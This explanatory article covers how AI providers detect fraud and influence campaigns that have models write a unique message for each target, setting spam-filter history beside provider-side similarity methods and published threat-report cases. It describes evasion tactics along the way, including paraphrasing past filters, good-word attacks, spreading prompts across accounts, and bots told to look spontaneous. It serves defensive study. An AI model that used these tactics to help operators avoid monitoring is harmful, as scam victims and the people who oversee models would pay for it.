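# Detecting AI misuse campaigns when every message is unique

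## What a misuse campaign looks like to an AI provider

Companies that run large language models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), employ teams to find customers who use the models for crime or deception. These teams mostly look for schemes that are older than AI, such as romance scams, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and influence operations, in which someone uses fake accounts or fake news sites to push a political line. A fraudster who once sent the same letter to thousands of people can now have a model write a different one for each person, but much fraud detection depends on the letters being alike.

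A *misuse campaign* is a set of model uses that serve one harmful purpose under one *operator*, the person or organisation running it. An operator with fifty accounts may still be running one campaign. The smallest unit in the provider's records is the *exchange*, one request to a model and its response. In *per-target generation*, the operator has a model write a separate message for each recipient, so no two messages match.

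### One scam, sent two ways

In an invented example, an operator wants 400 bakery owners to pay a fake trademark renewal fee. The old method is to send a form letter that warns that the trademark lapses on Friday and gives a link to pay 180 euros. Only the names of the owner and the bakery change.

A mail filter can catch this by volume, since one sender sends 400 letters within an hour. It can also catch it by duplication, because the letters are *near-duplicates*, meaning they share most of their wording but aren't identical. And it can learn the *template*, the fixed text into which the operator inserts each target's details, and recognise it next month when the same operator writes to florists. Volume, duplication and shared templates are *aggregate signals*, evidence that appears only across many messages or accounts.

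Now the operator gives a model each bakery's website and asks for a personal note. One owner receives a warm paragraph that praises her rye bread and asks whether she knows about Friday's deadline. Another gets three stiff lines from a supposed law firm. The fee and the payment page are the same, but the letters have no sentence in common and no longer follow a template. The volume is still high unless the operator slows down or spreads the sending over many addresses. The template is now in the prompt, because the operator gives the model more or less the same instructions 400 times, with a different website each time.

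Real cases come fairly close to this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm called Nimbus Hub. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and told the model to build the email around that person's career. The details changed, but every draft had to establish the firm's credentials, flatter the recipient, promise good pay, reassure them and steer the conversation to a video call.

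A Chinese-language phishing group described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) went a step further by researching how to use a rival model, DeepSeek, to scan web pages, build a list of targets from them and generate content to suit each target. OpenAI could not confirm that the group ever did this. Neither case amounts to thousands of individually written messages. The clearest evidence of scale comes from live conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that AI personas in a network of fake dating apps talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

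### Who sees what

No single company sees a whole misuse campaign. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) placed AI companies in the middle, between the email and internet providers that operators use earlier and the platforms that later distribute the result. Operators mostly came to the model after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts, but before they distributed finished products.

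| | AI provider | Mail service or social platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions behind the text | Prompts and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) | Nothing |
| The text itself | Every output, including drafts the operator throws away | Only what the operator sends or posts |
| Account data | Sign-up, payment and network data for the model account | Sign-up and network data for the sending account |
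| Delivery | Usually nothing | Recipients, times, links |
| Victims | Usually only what the operator types or pastes in | Replies, complaints, blocks |

There are exceptions to the "usually" in the table, because operators can be careless about what they paste. Workers in a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, including how much money they hoped to eventually extract from each one. OpenAI inferred from these inputs that the group might be handling hundreds of targets at a time, but it could not verify the claim. In the Nimbus Hub case, it could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

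Public posts are easier to trace than private mail because an investigator can search the open web for the wording of an output. In another case from the same set, a user connected to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The six texts were all different, but OpenAI could link them through the prompt.

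The company hosting a model has a log that ties each request to an account, while the victim or the platform has a record of the harmful act. Neither can connect the two from its own records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. The paper is about AI agents, programs that use a model to act with little supervision, but it notes that human attackers create the same difficulty.

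Their example is a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed an anomaly in one of its own evaluations. It became clear whose agent was responsible only after the two inquiries were connected. Nobody had intended the attack, so it isn't a misuse campaign in the sense used here, but there was the same gap between Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's.

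### What unique text costs each defender

Unique text deprives a mail service of its easiest evidence, which is repeated wording. Scam filters learn known wording, senders and web addresses. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a paper about draining the computing budgets of automated scammers, points out that a language model can evade filters that match wording by paraphrasing. In the bakery case, the service still has the payment page, the sending address, the rate of sending and complaints from owners who recognized the scam. But it has lost an easy way to connect the 400 letters and block the last one because somebody reported the first. If all the letters carry the same payment link, the service may be able to connect them that way instead.

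The AI provider can easily group the letters, because one account requested them all with nearly the same instructions, but it can't easily tell that they are fraudulent. Recruiters, charities and software salespeople also request personalized emails by the hundred, and a prompt about lapsing trademarks could come from a real trademark agent. The bakery owners don't complain to the provider, because they don't know whose model wrote the letters.

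OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or building a website. It says it handles these by looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. In the Nimbus Hub case, some requests looked like ordinary recruitment drafts, but the fake corporate identity and the interest in geopolitics raised suspicion.

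When every message is unique, the provider also can't search its accounts for copies of a known scam letter. Its better view of a campaign depends on the operator keeping the work in one place. Prompts spread over many accounts look like they come from many small customers, and operators do divide their work among several companies' models. If an operator runs a model on its own machines, the provider has no record of that work. The Chinese influence operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 seems to have relied partly on such locally run models, and OpenAI learned of them because a participant used ChatGPT to polish the operation's status reports.

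### Chat accounts, developer access and resellers

What the provider can see also depends on how the operator reaches the model. A chat subscription shows the most about the person. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, lists name, email address, phone number, payment information, device type, IP address and times of access, along with everything the user types and the model returns. Some of these details may be false, but even a false phone number can link two accounts if the operator uses it for both.

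Developers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). The provider's customer is then an organisation, and the people typing may be that organisation's customers, about whom the provider knows little. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not apply to those users and referred them to the policy of the company whose app they were using. However, the provider does receive the developer's system prompt, which is a natural place for a template.

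By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, responses and automated classifier results. Approved customers can have *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. This makes it harder to detect signals that appear only across many interactions. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

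The provider needs the developer's help to tell an organisation's users apart. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a stable string, such as a hash (a scrambled version) of a username, that links activity to one end user without naming the person. Developers have an incentive to comply, because when OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above its thresholds, it may temporarily cut off only the affected user if the developer supplies identifiers, and the entire organisation if not. This works well when an honest developer has a few bad users, but if the developer is the campaign's operator, the operator controls the identifiers.

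A *reseller* passes many customers' requests to a model through its own accounts. Some resellers operate openly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, for example, explains how customers of its gateway, which routes requests to several AI companies, can send an identifier for each end user. Other resellers conceal their customers, so the provider can't assume that each account has a single operator. In one relay that Anthropic uncovered, a single account held the work of a dozen unrelated people.

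### Measuring a detector

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and builds a detector that gives these results. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Abusive accounts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,590 | 989,410 | 1,000,000 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate accounts or messages that the detector wrongly flags. Here it is 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts or messages that are abusive, which here is 600 out of 10,590, or about 5.7%. Precision is low despite the 1% false-positive rate because legitimate customers far outnumber abusive ones. An investigator who opens a flagged account will therefore find a legitimate customer about 17 times out of 18.

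*Recall* is the share of all campaigns, found and unfound, that the provider detects. It counts campaigns rather than accounts, so the table alone does not determine it. Say the 1,000 abusive accounts belong to 100 campaigns of ten accounts each. If the 600 flagged accounts make up 60 complete campaigns, the detector has missed the other 40. If they instead include six accounts from each campaign, recall could reach 100%, provided that investigators recognise the flagged accounts as part of a campaign. A worse problem in practice is that a real provider doesn't know the number in the table's "abusive, not flagged" cell.

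### From a lead to a published case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators work. They detect concerning activity through the company's own tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They then investigate what the actor was doing and how, attribute the activity to someone where the evidence allows, and disrupt it by banning the accounts involved. They use what they learned to strengthen classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share findings with governments, partners and the public where relevant.

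Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several layers of detection. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude, monitor exchanges in real time, each for a particular kind of violation. Such a classifier could well find no violation in any of the 400 bakery letters. For behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, which summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Investigators also compare accounts with typical usage, looking for signs such as a sudden spike in activity.

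Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this human-led work as a safety net for harms that standard detection misses. Automated safeguards and investigators together identified the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and later analysed as a group.

Some cases end up in a *threat report*, a provider's published account of campaigns it has found and stopped. These reports supply much of the public evidence on how campaigns look to providers. OpenAI's reports follow a fixed form, adapted from a framework used by the network-analysis firm Graphika. Each case covers the *actor* (who was behind it, as far as OpenAI can tell), the *behaviour* (how they worked), the *completions* (what they had the model produce) and the *impact*. The impact is often the least detailed part, for the reasons in the table of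 who sees what. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers nine months and seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to scams, with cases chosen because they were notable, not because they were typical.

A team that faces unique messages can borrow from mail filtering, since spammers began varying their text long before language models existed. The team then has to find what still repeats behind the messages, combine weak evidence within each account, and work out which accounts share an operator. It can decide how much evidence justifies a flag only after these steps, taking into account false alarms and privacy limits on what it may read. To act on a finding, the team exchanges leads with other companies, bans accounts, and watches for the operator's return. Finally, it has to estimate how many campaigns it never found, the task for which it has the least data.

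## How spam filters coped when messages stopped being identical

Mail services faced this problem more than twenty years before AI companies did. By the early 2000s spammers were varying their messages so that no two were exactly alike, and filter designers responded by looking for features that were harder to vary. Some of those defences still work on text from a language model, but the oldest rely on an assumption about synonyms that no longer holds.

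### Shared fingerprints and random text

If a thousand people receive the same email, they can find this out without showing each other their mail. Each person's mail program computes a *checksum* (also called a hash or digest) from the text and sends only this short code to a shared server. The server can match the emails because identical texts produce identical codes.

Vipul's Razor, a collaborative filtering network of that period, stored the signature of each spam message a user reported, and other users' mail programs checked new mail against those signatures. The first version sometimes blocked legitimate bulk mail because of bad reports, so the second version gave every reporter a reputation and let users revoke reports they disagreed with.

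Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses* describes a system, in use since the winter of 2000–2001, that detects bulk mail without needing complaints. A mail server sends in the checksums of each message and learns how many recipients have received mail with the same ones. If the count exceeds a threshold the server has set, it can reject the message. The count measures only whether mail is bulk, so recipients have to whitelist the newsletters they asked for.

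An ordinary checksum changes completely when one character changes. Spammers exploited this by inserting a few random characters, known as hash busters, into each copy. Filter designers switched to fuzzy hashes, which give similar codes for similar texts. *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (Damiani et al., 2004) studied one of these, Nilsimsa, and adapted it to resist tampering.

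Nilsimsa slides a window of five characters along the message and takes groups of three characters from it at each step. A hash function assigns each group to one of 256 counters. In the adapted version, the program compares each counter with its usual level in a large collection of mail, and writes a 1 if the result is above the median and a 0 if it isn't. The resulting 256 bits are the digest. Two unrelated messages agree on about 128 bits by chance, so the similarity score is the number of matching bits minus 128.

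Nilsimsa's designer proposed treating two messages as the same if they scored above 24. Damiani and colleagues calculated that two random messages had a 0.000135 probability of passing this test. Because a filter compares each new message with its whole catalogue, a legitimate message will match about 135 digests by accident if the catalogue holds a million spam digests. Damiani and colleagues raised the threshold to 54, which brought the chance of any accidental match below 1 in 100,000. In a trial with 2,500 legitimate messages and 2,500 spam messages, they saw no false positives.

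They then tried to disguise spam from this filter. Adding random characters hardly helped, even when the added text was two and a half times as long as the original. Text designed to exploit the hash function was much more effective, and an addition of about 10% was enough. Their remedy was to keep digests from several hash functions and pick among them at random. Razor's second version similarly hashed a randomly selected passage and changed the selection every so often, so that spammers couldn't know which part of the message would be hashed.

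Spam Resource's *What is Hashbusting?* (2010) called hash busters a lost cause, because nearly every filter that compared messages could match them despite the added text. Hash busters even became evidence against the sender. Many mail companies would immediately suspend a customer who used them, since legitimate senders have no reason to include random text.

The synonym test matters most for language models. Damiani and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the text with words from a thesaurus, and the digest still matched. They stopped at 20% because they thought further replacement would eventually alter the meaning. This was reasonable in 2004, when a program could only swap words one at a time, but a language model can rewrite the whole letter and keep the meaning. The Nilsimsa digests of the two bakery letters would probably be no more alike than those of any two business letters in English.

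### Scoring the words

Another approach was to judge whether a message read like spam, without looking for copies. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a filter that learned to do this from one user's mail. Graham had previously spent six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

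The statistical filter starts with two collections, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, each of about 4,000 messages. For every word it computes a spam probability:

$$p(w) = \frac{b/N_b}{b/N_b + 2g/N_g}$$

Here *b* and *g* are the number of times the word occurs in the spam and the legitimate mail, and *N_b* and *N_g* are the numbers of messages in the two collections. The filter caps each of the two fractions at 1 and keeps the result between 0.01 and 0.99. Graham doubled the legitimate count in order to make false positives less likely. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

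$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If *P* is above 0.9, the message is spam.

One of Graham's examples barely passed the threshold for spam. The fifteen words included "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, and "shortest" and "mandatory", each at about 0.047. "Madam" multiplies the odds of spam by 99, and "shortest" divides them by about 20. Eight of the fifteen words lowered the odds, but the other seven raised them by more. The final odds were about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 0.9027.

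The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in Graham's own mail and blocked nothing legitimate. Graham expected that if checksums became a serious obstacle, spammers would assemble their messages from interchangeable phrases. That would not defeat a word-scoring filter, because each unique message would still have to look like the recipient's ordinary mail to get through, which is hard for a sales pitch.

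The weak point is that innocent words lower a message's spam score. Suppose the example above also contained the word "continuation", which had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail because he wrote about programming. It would displace "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words, and the score would drop from 0.90 to about 0.02.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer would need. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, similar to Graham's, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which uses the same kind of word weights but fits them differently. They set both to a false-positive rate of 10%, which is high, partly because users label some mail wrongly. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

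| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Guess from public texts, with no access to the filter | 112 | 149 |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, because so many spammers had already done it that an arbitrary word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek considered looking for lists of unrelated words, but noted that an attacker could hide the words in plausible text, which a language model could generate.

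Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to more than 99%, but after retraining on examples of the attacks, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. Retraining requires a steady supply of correctly labelled mail, which spammers can also tamper with. Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a statistical filter unusable.

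Generating a separate message for each target may produce good words unintentionally. Graham pointed out that "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password for reaching his inbox, and that spammers would find it hard to tune messages against filters with a separate vocabulary for each user. A model given the text of a bakery's website can roughly predict the baker's vocabulary. A paragraph about rye bread, included to flatter the owner, also contains the sort of words that the owner's suppliers and customers use.

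### Recovering the template from its output

Most spam in the late 2000s came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers under central control. The spammer sent each computer a template, and the computer filled in the blanks and emailed the results. In February 2008, for example, the Storm botnet sent messages with subject lines such as "Get Facebook's FBI Files". Each message combined a headline from one list with a web address from another.

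In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) worked backwards from such messages to the template. They ran captured bots in a sealed environment and collected the spam that the bots tried to send. Their program, Judo, first finds *anchors*, passages of at least six characters that appear in every message in the same order. If the same few phrases recur between two anchors, Judo models that part of the template as a choice from a fixed list. Otherwise, it models the text as random characters of a certain type. The output is a regular expression, a search pattern that mail filters can use directly.

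The program has to decide when it has seen the whole of a list, because a pattern with an incomplete list will miss some spam. Suppose the rarest phrase so far accounts for a share *f* of *m* messages. If the list contained one more phrase, at least as common as that one, the probability of not having seen it yet would be at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{f}{1+f}\right)^m$$

If the rarest phrase appears once in four messages, this value is 0.41, so Judo can't yet reach the 99% confidence it requires. For a list of three brand names that appear equally often, it would need about 17 messages.

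Judo performed very well on the spam it was built for. The researchers took 10,676 real Storm templates and trained it on 1,000 messages from each. For the templates that advertised drugs or spread the botnet itself, Judo's patterns missed nothing in a further 4,000 messages. Spam that promoted cheap shares was harder to catch because it was very short, had no link and consisted almost entirely of long lists of phrases. The patterns still missed at most 0.22% of the messages for 99% of those templates. With only ten training messages per template, they missed 62% of the share spam on average.

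In a more realistic test, the researchers derived patterns from one bot's spam and tested them on spam from other bots in the same botnet. When Judo learned from batches of 100 messages, it missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam, depending on the botnet. The patterns matched none of about a million legitimate messages, although those for one botnet, Rustock, had produced a few false positives in an earlier test. By contrast, a commercial filter at the researchers' university recognised only 7.5% of the spam from a botnet called Gheg, which advertised drugs in German and routed its links through Google.

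Judo needs some text that stays the same from message to message. If the 400 bakery letters have no sentence in common, its only useful anchor is the payment link, and its pattern amounts to "any letter that contains this link". A simple list of bad web addresses would catch the same letters. If every letter also has its own link, there may be no anchor. Judo discards a pattern that contains neither an anchor nor a complete list, because it could match anything.

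Campaign size also matters. A batch of 100 messages is a tiny fraction of a botnet's output, since individual machines sent more than 100 a minute in these tests, but it is a quarter of the bakery campaign.

Pitsillidis and colleagues expected spammers to respond with more complicated templates, or by giving each bot a template with its own peculiarities. But they thought spammers could vary a message only so far and still sell something, because subject lines had to be roughly grammatical and scrambled words would drive away buyers. Like the 20% limit on synonyms, this was a limit on the programs that wrote spam in 2010, whereas per-target generation varies everything while keeping the grammar correct.

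### Signals outside the text

Other researchers had stopped relying on the text years earlier. Ramachandran and Feamster (2006) argued in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* that spammers can change a message's content much more easily than the internet provider, address range or botnet that sends it. They registered a domain with no real users, so everything it received was spam, and collected more than 10 million messages over 17 months.

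Most of the spam came from a few regions of the internet's address space, but so did most legitimate mail, which made spam hard to block by region. Blocking individual addresses was also difficult because few bots stayed at one address for long. About three-quarters of the identified bots were active only once, for less than two minutes, and most sent the domain fewer than 100 messages over the whole period. About 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one of eight blacklists, but even the most aggressive single list missed about half.

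Hao, Syed and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Spammers with SNARE*, tried to judge senders by how they send mail, so that even an address with no history would provide some evidence. Their system uses thirteen features, including the distance between sender and recipient, the number of other mail senders at neighbouring addresses, the time of day, and the sender's network. Distance is informative because people mostly write to people nearby. In their data, 90% of the most clearly legitimate mail travelled about 2,500 miles or less, whereas spam tended to travel further.

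The researchers tested the system on two weeks of logs from the security company McAfee, which covered about 25 million messages a day. It detected about 70% of spammers with a false-positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3%, roughly as good as the blacklists of the time. The labels came from McAfee's own scoring system, so these figures partly measure agreement with an existing filter. Because the system misses about 30% of spammers, it isn't enough by itself, and the researchers proposed it as a first pass. But none of its thirteen features depends on a message's wording, so using a language model to reword messages wouldn't help a spammer evade it.

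Mail services also made it harder to forge a sender. Under the SPF standard, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Another standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. Once a receiving service knows that mail comes from a domain, it can track the domain's sending history. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their mail, make marketing messages easy to unsubscribe from, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%.

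These rules work best against large senders with something to lose. A scammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, and 400 letters are far below Google's threshold. The scammer can also use a webmail provider's good reputation by opening an account there. When Pitsillidis and colleagues checked a busy mail server on one day in 2009, about 16% of the spam came from servers with a high reputation, and nearly half of that came from a single webmail provider.

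Payment was an even narrower bottleneck. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam from the link in the message to the bank that took the money. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, visited the sites behind them, and made more than a hundred purchases to see which banks processed the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in the spam. Spammers could replace domains and bots cheaply, but they struggled to find new banks willing to take their business.

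The bakery scam has a bottleneck of this kind, since all 400 owners have to send their 180 euros somewhere. Other campaigns may not have one. A phisher who steals passwords doesn't need a bank to process cards, and an influence operation usually doesn't ask its audience for money.

### Mail from language models

Language models have since become a common tool for spammers. *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Wei Hao, Van Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. By April 2025, about 51% of the spam appeared to be AI-written, compared with 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. Adoption was slower in business email compromise even though it is more targeted, and generating a separate message for each target would seem most useful there.

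These percentages need care because programs that recognise AI text make mistakes, and a legitimate marketing company may use the same models. The sample also contained only emails that Barracuda had caught. It shows that a modern filter can catch some AI-written mail, but it can't be used to estimate how much got past.

The best-known experiment on whether such messages fool people is now dated because it used models from 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 participants in four groups. An AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized email.

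| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
| --- | ---: |
| Generic phishing message (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI system alone | 54% |
| AI system with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The difference between 12% and 54% is much too large to be explained by the small group size. Personal detail made the emails far more effective, and a model could supply it about as well as an expert. The information the system gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants.

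The same researchers also tested language models as phishing detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to judge the intention behind a set of emails, recognised about 97% of the phishing messages and raised no false alarms. The test was small, and a mail service that handles billions of messages would need a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate. Still, a detector like this doesn't need to have seen the wording before, because it can flag an email in which a stranger asks for money by Friday, however the request is phrased.

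In a 2025 trial, Heiding and Reuters tested phishing emails written by commercial chatbots on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The participants and emails differed too much from those of 2024 for the two results to show a trend. But the results suggest that whether a model wrote the email matters less than what the model knows about the recipient.

### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

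Spammers needed volume because hardly anyone answered them. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million. Pitsillidis and colleagues mentioned one campaign that sent almost 350 million messages from nine templates. Sending on that scale required thousands of machines and left traces in many people's mail, which checksum counts, blacklists and Judo all exploited.

A targeted campaign can be much smaller than a bulk one. Suppose the bakery letters do as well as Heiding's emails, so that 216 of the 400 owners click, and one in fifty of those pays the fee. The operator gets about four payments. At 15 responses per million, a spammer would have to send more than a quarter of a million messages to get four responses. The real click rate would probably be lower than in an experiment with volunteers, but the operator could send many times more letters and still send far fewer than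 the spammer. An operator of this size can use one webmail account and stay well below a bulk threshold.

AI providers also lack the labels that kept spam filters up to date, because they get no reports from the bakery owners. Retraining worked for Lowd and Meek because Hotmail users had told the company which messages were spam, and Vipul's Razor was also built on such reports.

An AI provider sees the prompt, which no mail filter ever did. Pitsillidis and colleagues had to run captured bots in a laboratory because getting the templates directly meant decoding each botnet's private communications, which was very slow. If the operator pastes in the same instructions each time, a provider that keeps logs already has the template, and the old methods for finding near-duplicates may work on the prompts even though they fail on the messages.

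The operator can vary the prompts too, much as Pitsillidis and colleagues feared that spammers would give each bot its own template. Judo had almost no false positives partly because its captured bots sent only spam, so every pattern it extracted came from spam. An AI provider's logs also contain legitimate use, so a template found there may belong to a legitimate business.

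## Finding what repeats behind unique messages

To find a template in its logs, an AI provider needs to measure how similar two texts are. Counting shared wording stops working when an operator paraphrases. Comparing meaning works better on paraphrased text, but it tends to group the operator with honest customers who do similar work.

### Counting shared phrases

The usual method cuts each text into *shingles*, which are overlapping sequences of a few words. With three-word shingles, "the trademark lapses on Friday" becomes "the trademark lapses", "trademark lapses on" and "lapses on Friday". The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either text:

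$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the bakery operator uses a 200-word prompt and changes only the eight-word field that gives the bakery's name and web address. Each prompt has 198 shingles. Ten of them include at least one word from that field, since eight begin inside it and two just before it. The other 188 are the same in every prompt. Two prompts therefore have 198 + 198 − 188 = 208 distinct shingles between them, and their similarity is 188/208, or about 0.90.

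The letters themselves would score far lower. If each has 150 words and the only phrase they share is "the trademark lapses on Friday", the similarity is 3/293, or about 0.01.

Jaccard similarity works less well when the changing part is long. Suppose the operator replaces the eight-word field with 1,000 words from each bakery's website. The prompts still share 188 shingles, but each now has 1,190, so the similarity falls to 188/2,192, or about 0.09. The provider can instead measure what share of the template's shingles appears in a prompt, which is still 100%. This requires knowing the template, but the provider can get a rough version by keeping the text that two suspicious prompts share, much as Botnet Judo did with spam. If the operator puts the fixed instructions in a system prompt, the provider can match identical system prompts with an ordinary checksum.

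Comparing every pair of prompts would take too long, since a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. *MinHash*, which search engines adopted in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, replaces each text with a short signature. A hash function gives each shingle a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each text. Each of the 208 shingles in the two bakery prompts is equally likely to have the smallest number. The prompts get the same minimum only if the shingle with that number is one of the 188 they share, so the chance of a match is 188/208, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching minimums estimates the similarity to within a few hundredths.

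The program can also avoid comparing most of the signatures. It divides the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight, and compares two prompts only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{16}$$

The chance that the program compares the two bakery prompts is about 99.99%. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.3, it is about 0.1%, so the program skips nearly all pairs that have little in common.

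### Comparing meaning

Shingles miss texts that make the same request in different words. "Write a friendly reminder that the owner's trademark expires soon" and "Draft a warm note saying the brand registration is about to lapse" have no three-word shingle in common. An *embedding* model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

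$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and it is usually close to 0 for unrelated texts.

Text from language models often repeats the same meaning in different words. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had 23 models answer 390 open-ended prompts 50 times each. Two answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers by two different people. The Jaccard similarity of the models' answers, based on four-character sequences, was only 0.275, compared with 0.133 for the people's answers.

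The bakery letters would probably be less alike than this, because the model reads a different website for each one. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that changing the prompt reliably made a model's responses more varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed how a high similarity score can mislead. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had used scores above 0.8, compared with a median of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts, as evidence that models converge on the same ideas. Schaeffer's team found that when two responses to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. An AI provider has the same problem, because two letters about trademark renewal will score high just for sharing a subject. The provider should therefore compare a suspicious group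 with honest letters about trademarks rather than with random traffic.

A third measure is repeated grammar. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech and looks for recurring sequences of four to eight tags. "A warm note about your rye bread" and "a kind word about your plum cake" give the same sequence, although they share only three words. But these patterns may come from the model, in which case they would appear in every customer's letters.

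### What repeated in three influence operations

A *behavioural signature* is a recurring pattern in how an operator works, such as timing, batch size or output format, that a detector can look for. Several operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report had clear signatures even though their texts varied.

The largest was a network of about 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and rewrote some stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. All the prompts specified the same structure in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other software can read, along with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. This let the operator publish automatically.

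The sites' operators were less careful about timing. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone varied by region, but anyone monitoring the sites could have noticed the timing without seeing any prompts.

In Kenya, one operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. A Bangladeshi fake-news script also worked in fixed batches.

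An operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates produced much more varied output. Its operator used Claude to write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament, and files on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE. These documents share no wording or format, so comparing them would reveal little. But the operator had built a doctrine file into the setup of a private AI platform, so Claude received the same mission, "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", in hundreds of sessions. A provider that compared the standing instructions would have found almost the same text every time.

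Anthropic found the account behind the news sites during wider investigations in the region, the Kenyan operation after a tip, and the UAE-linked one through internal investigations that it doesn't describe further. It doesn't say that repeated prompts led to any of these discoveries, and it built detections around all three signatures afterwards. The cases show that operators with varied output can have very repetitive workflows, but they are weak evidence that a provider can discover a new operation by looking for repetition.

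### Clio and what followed it

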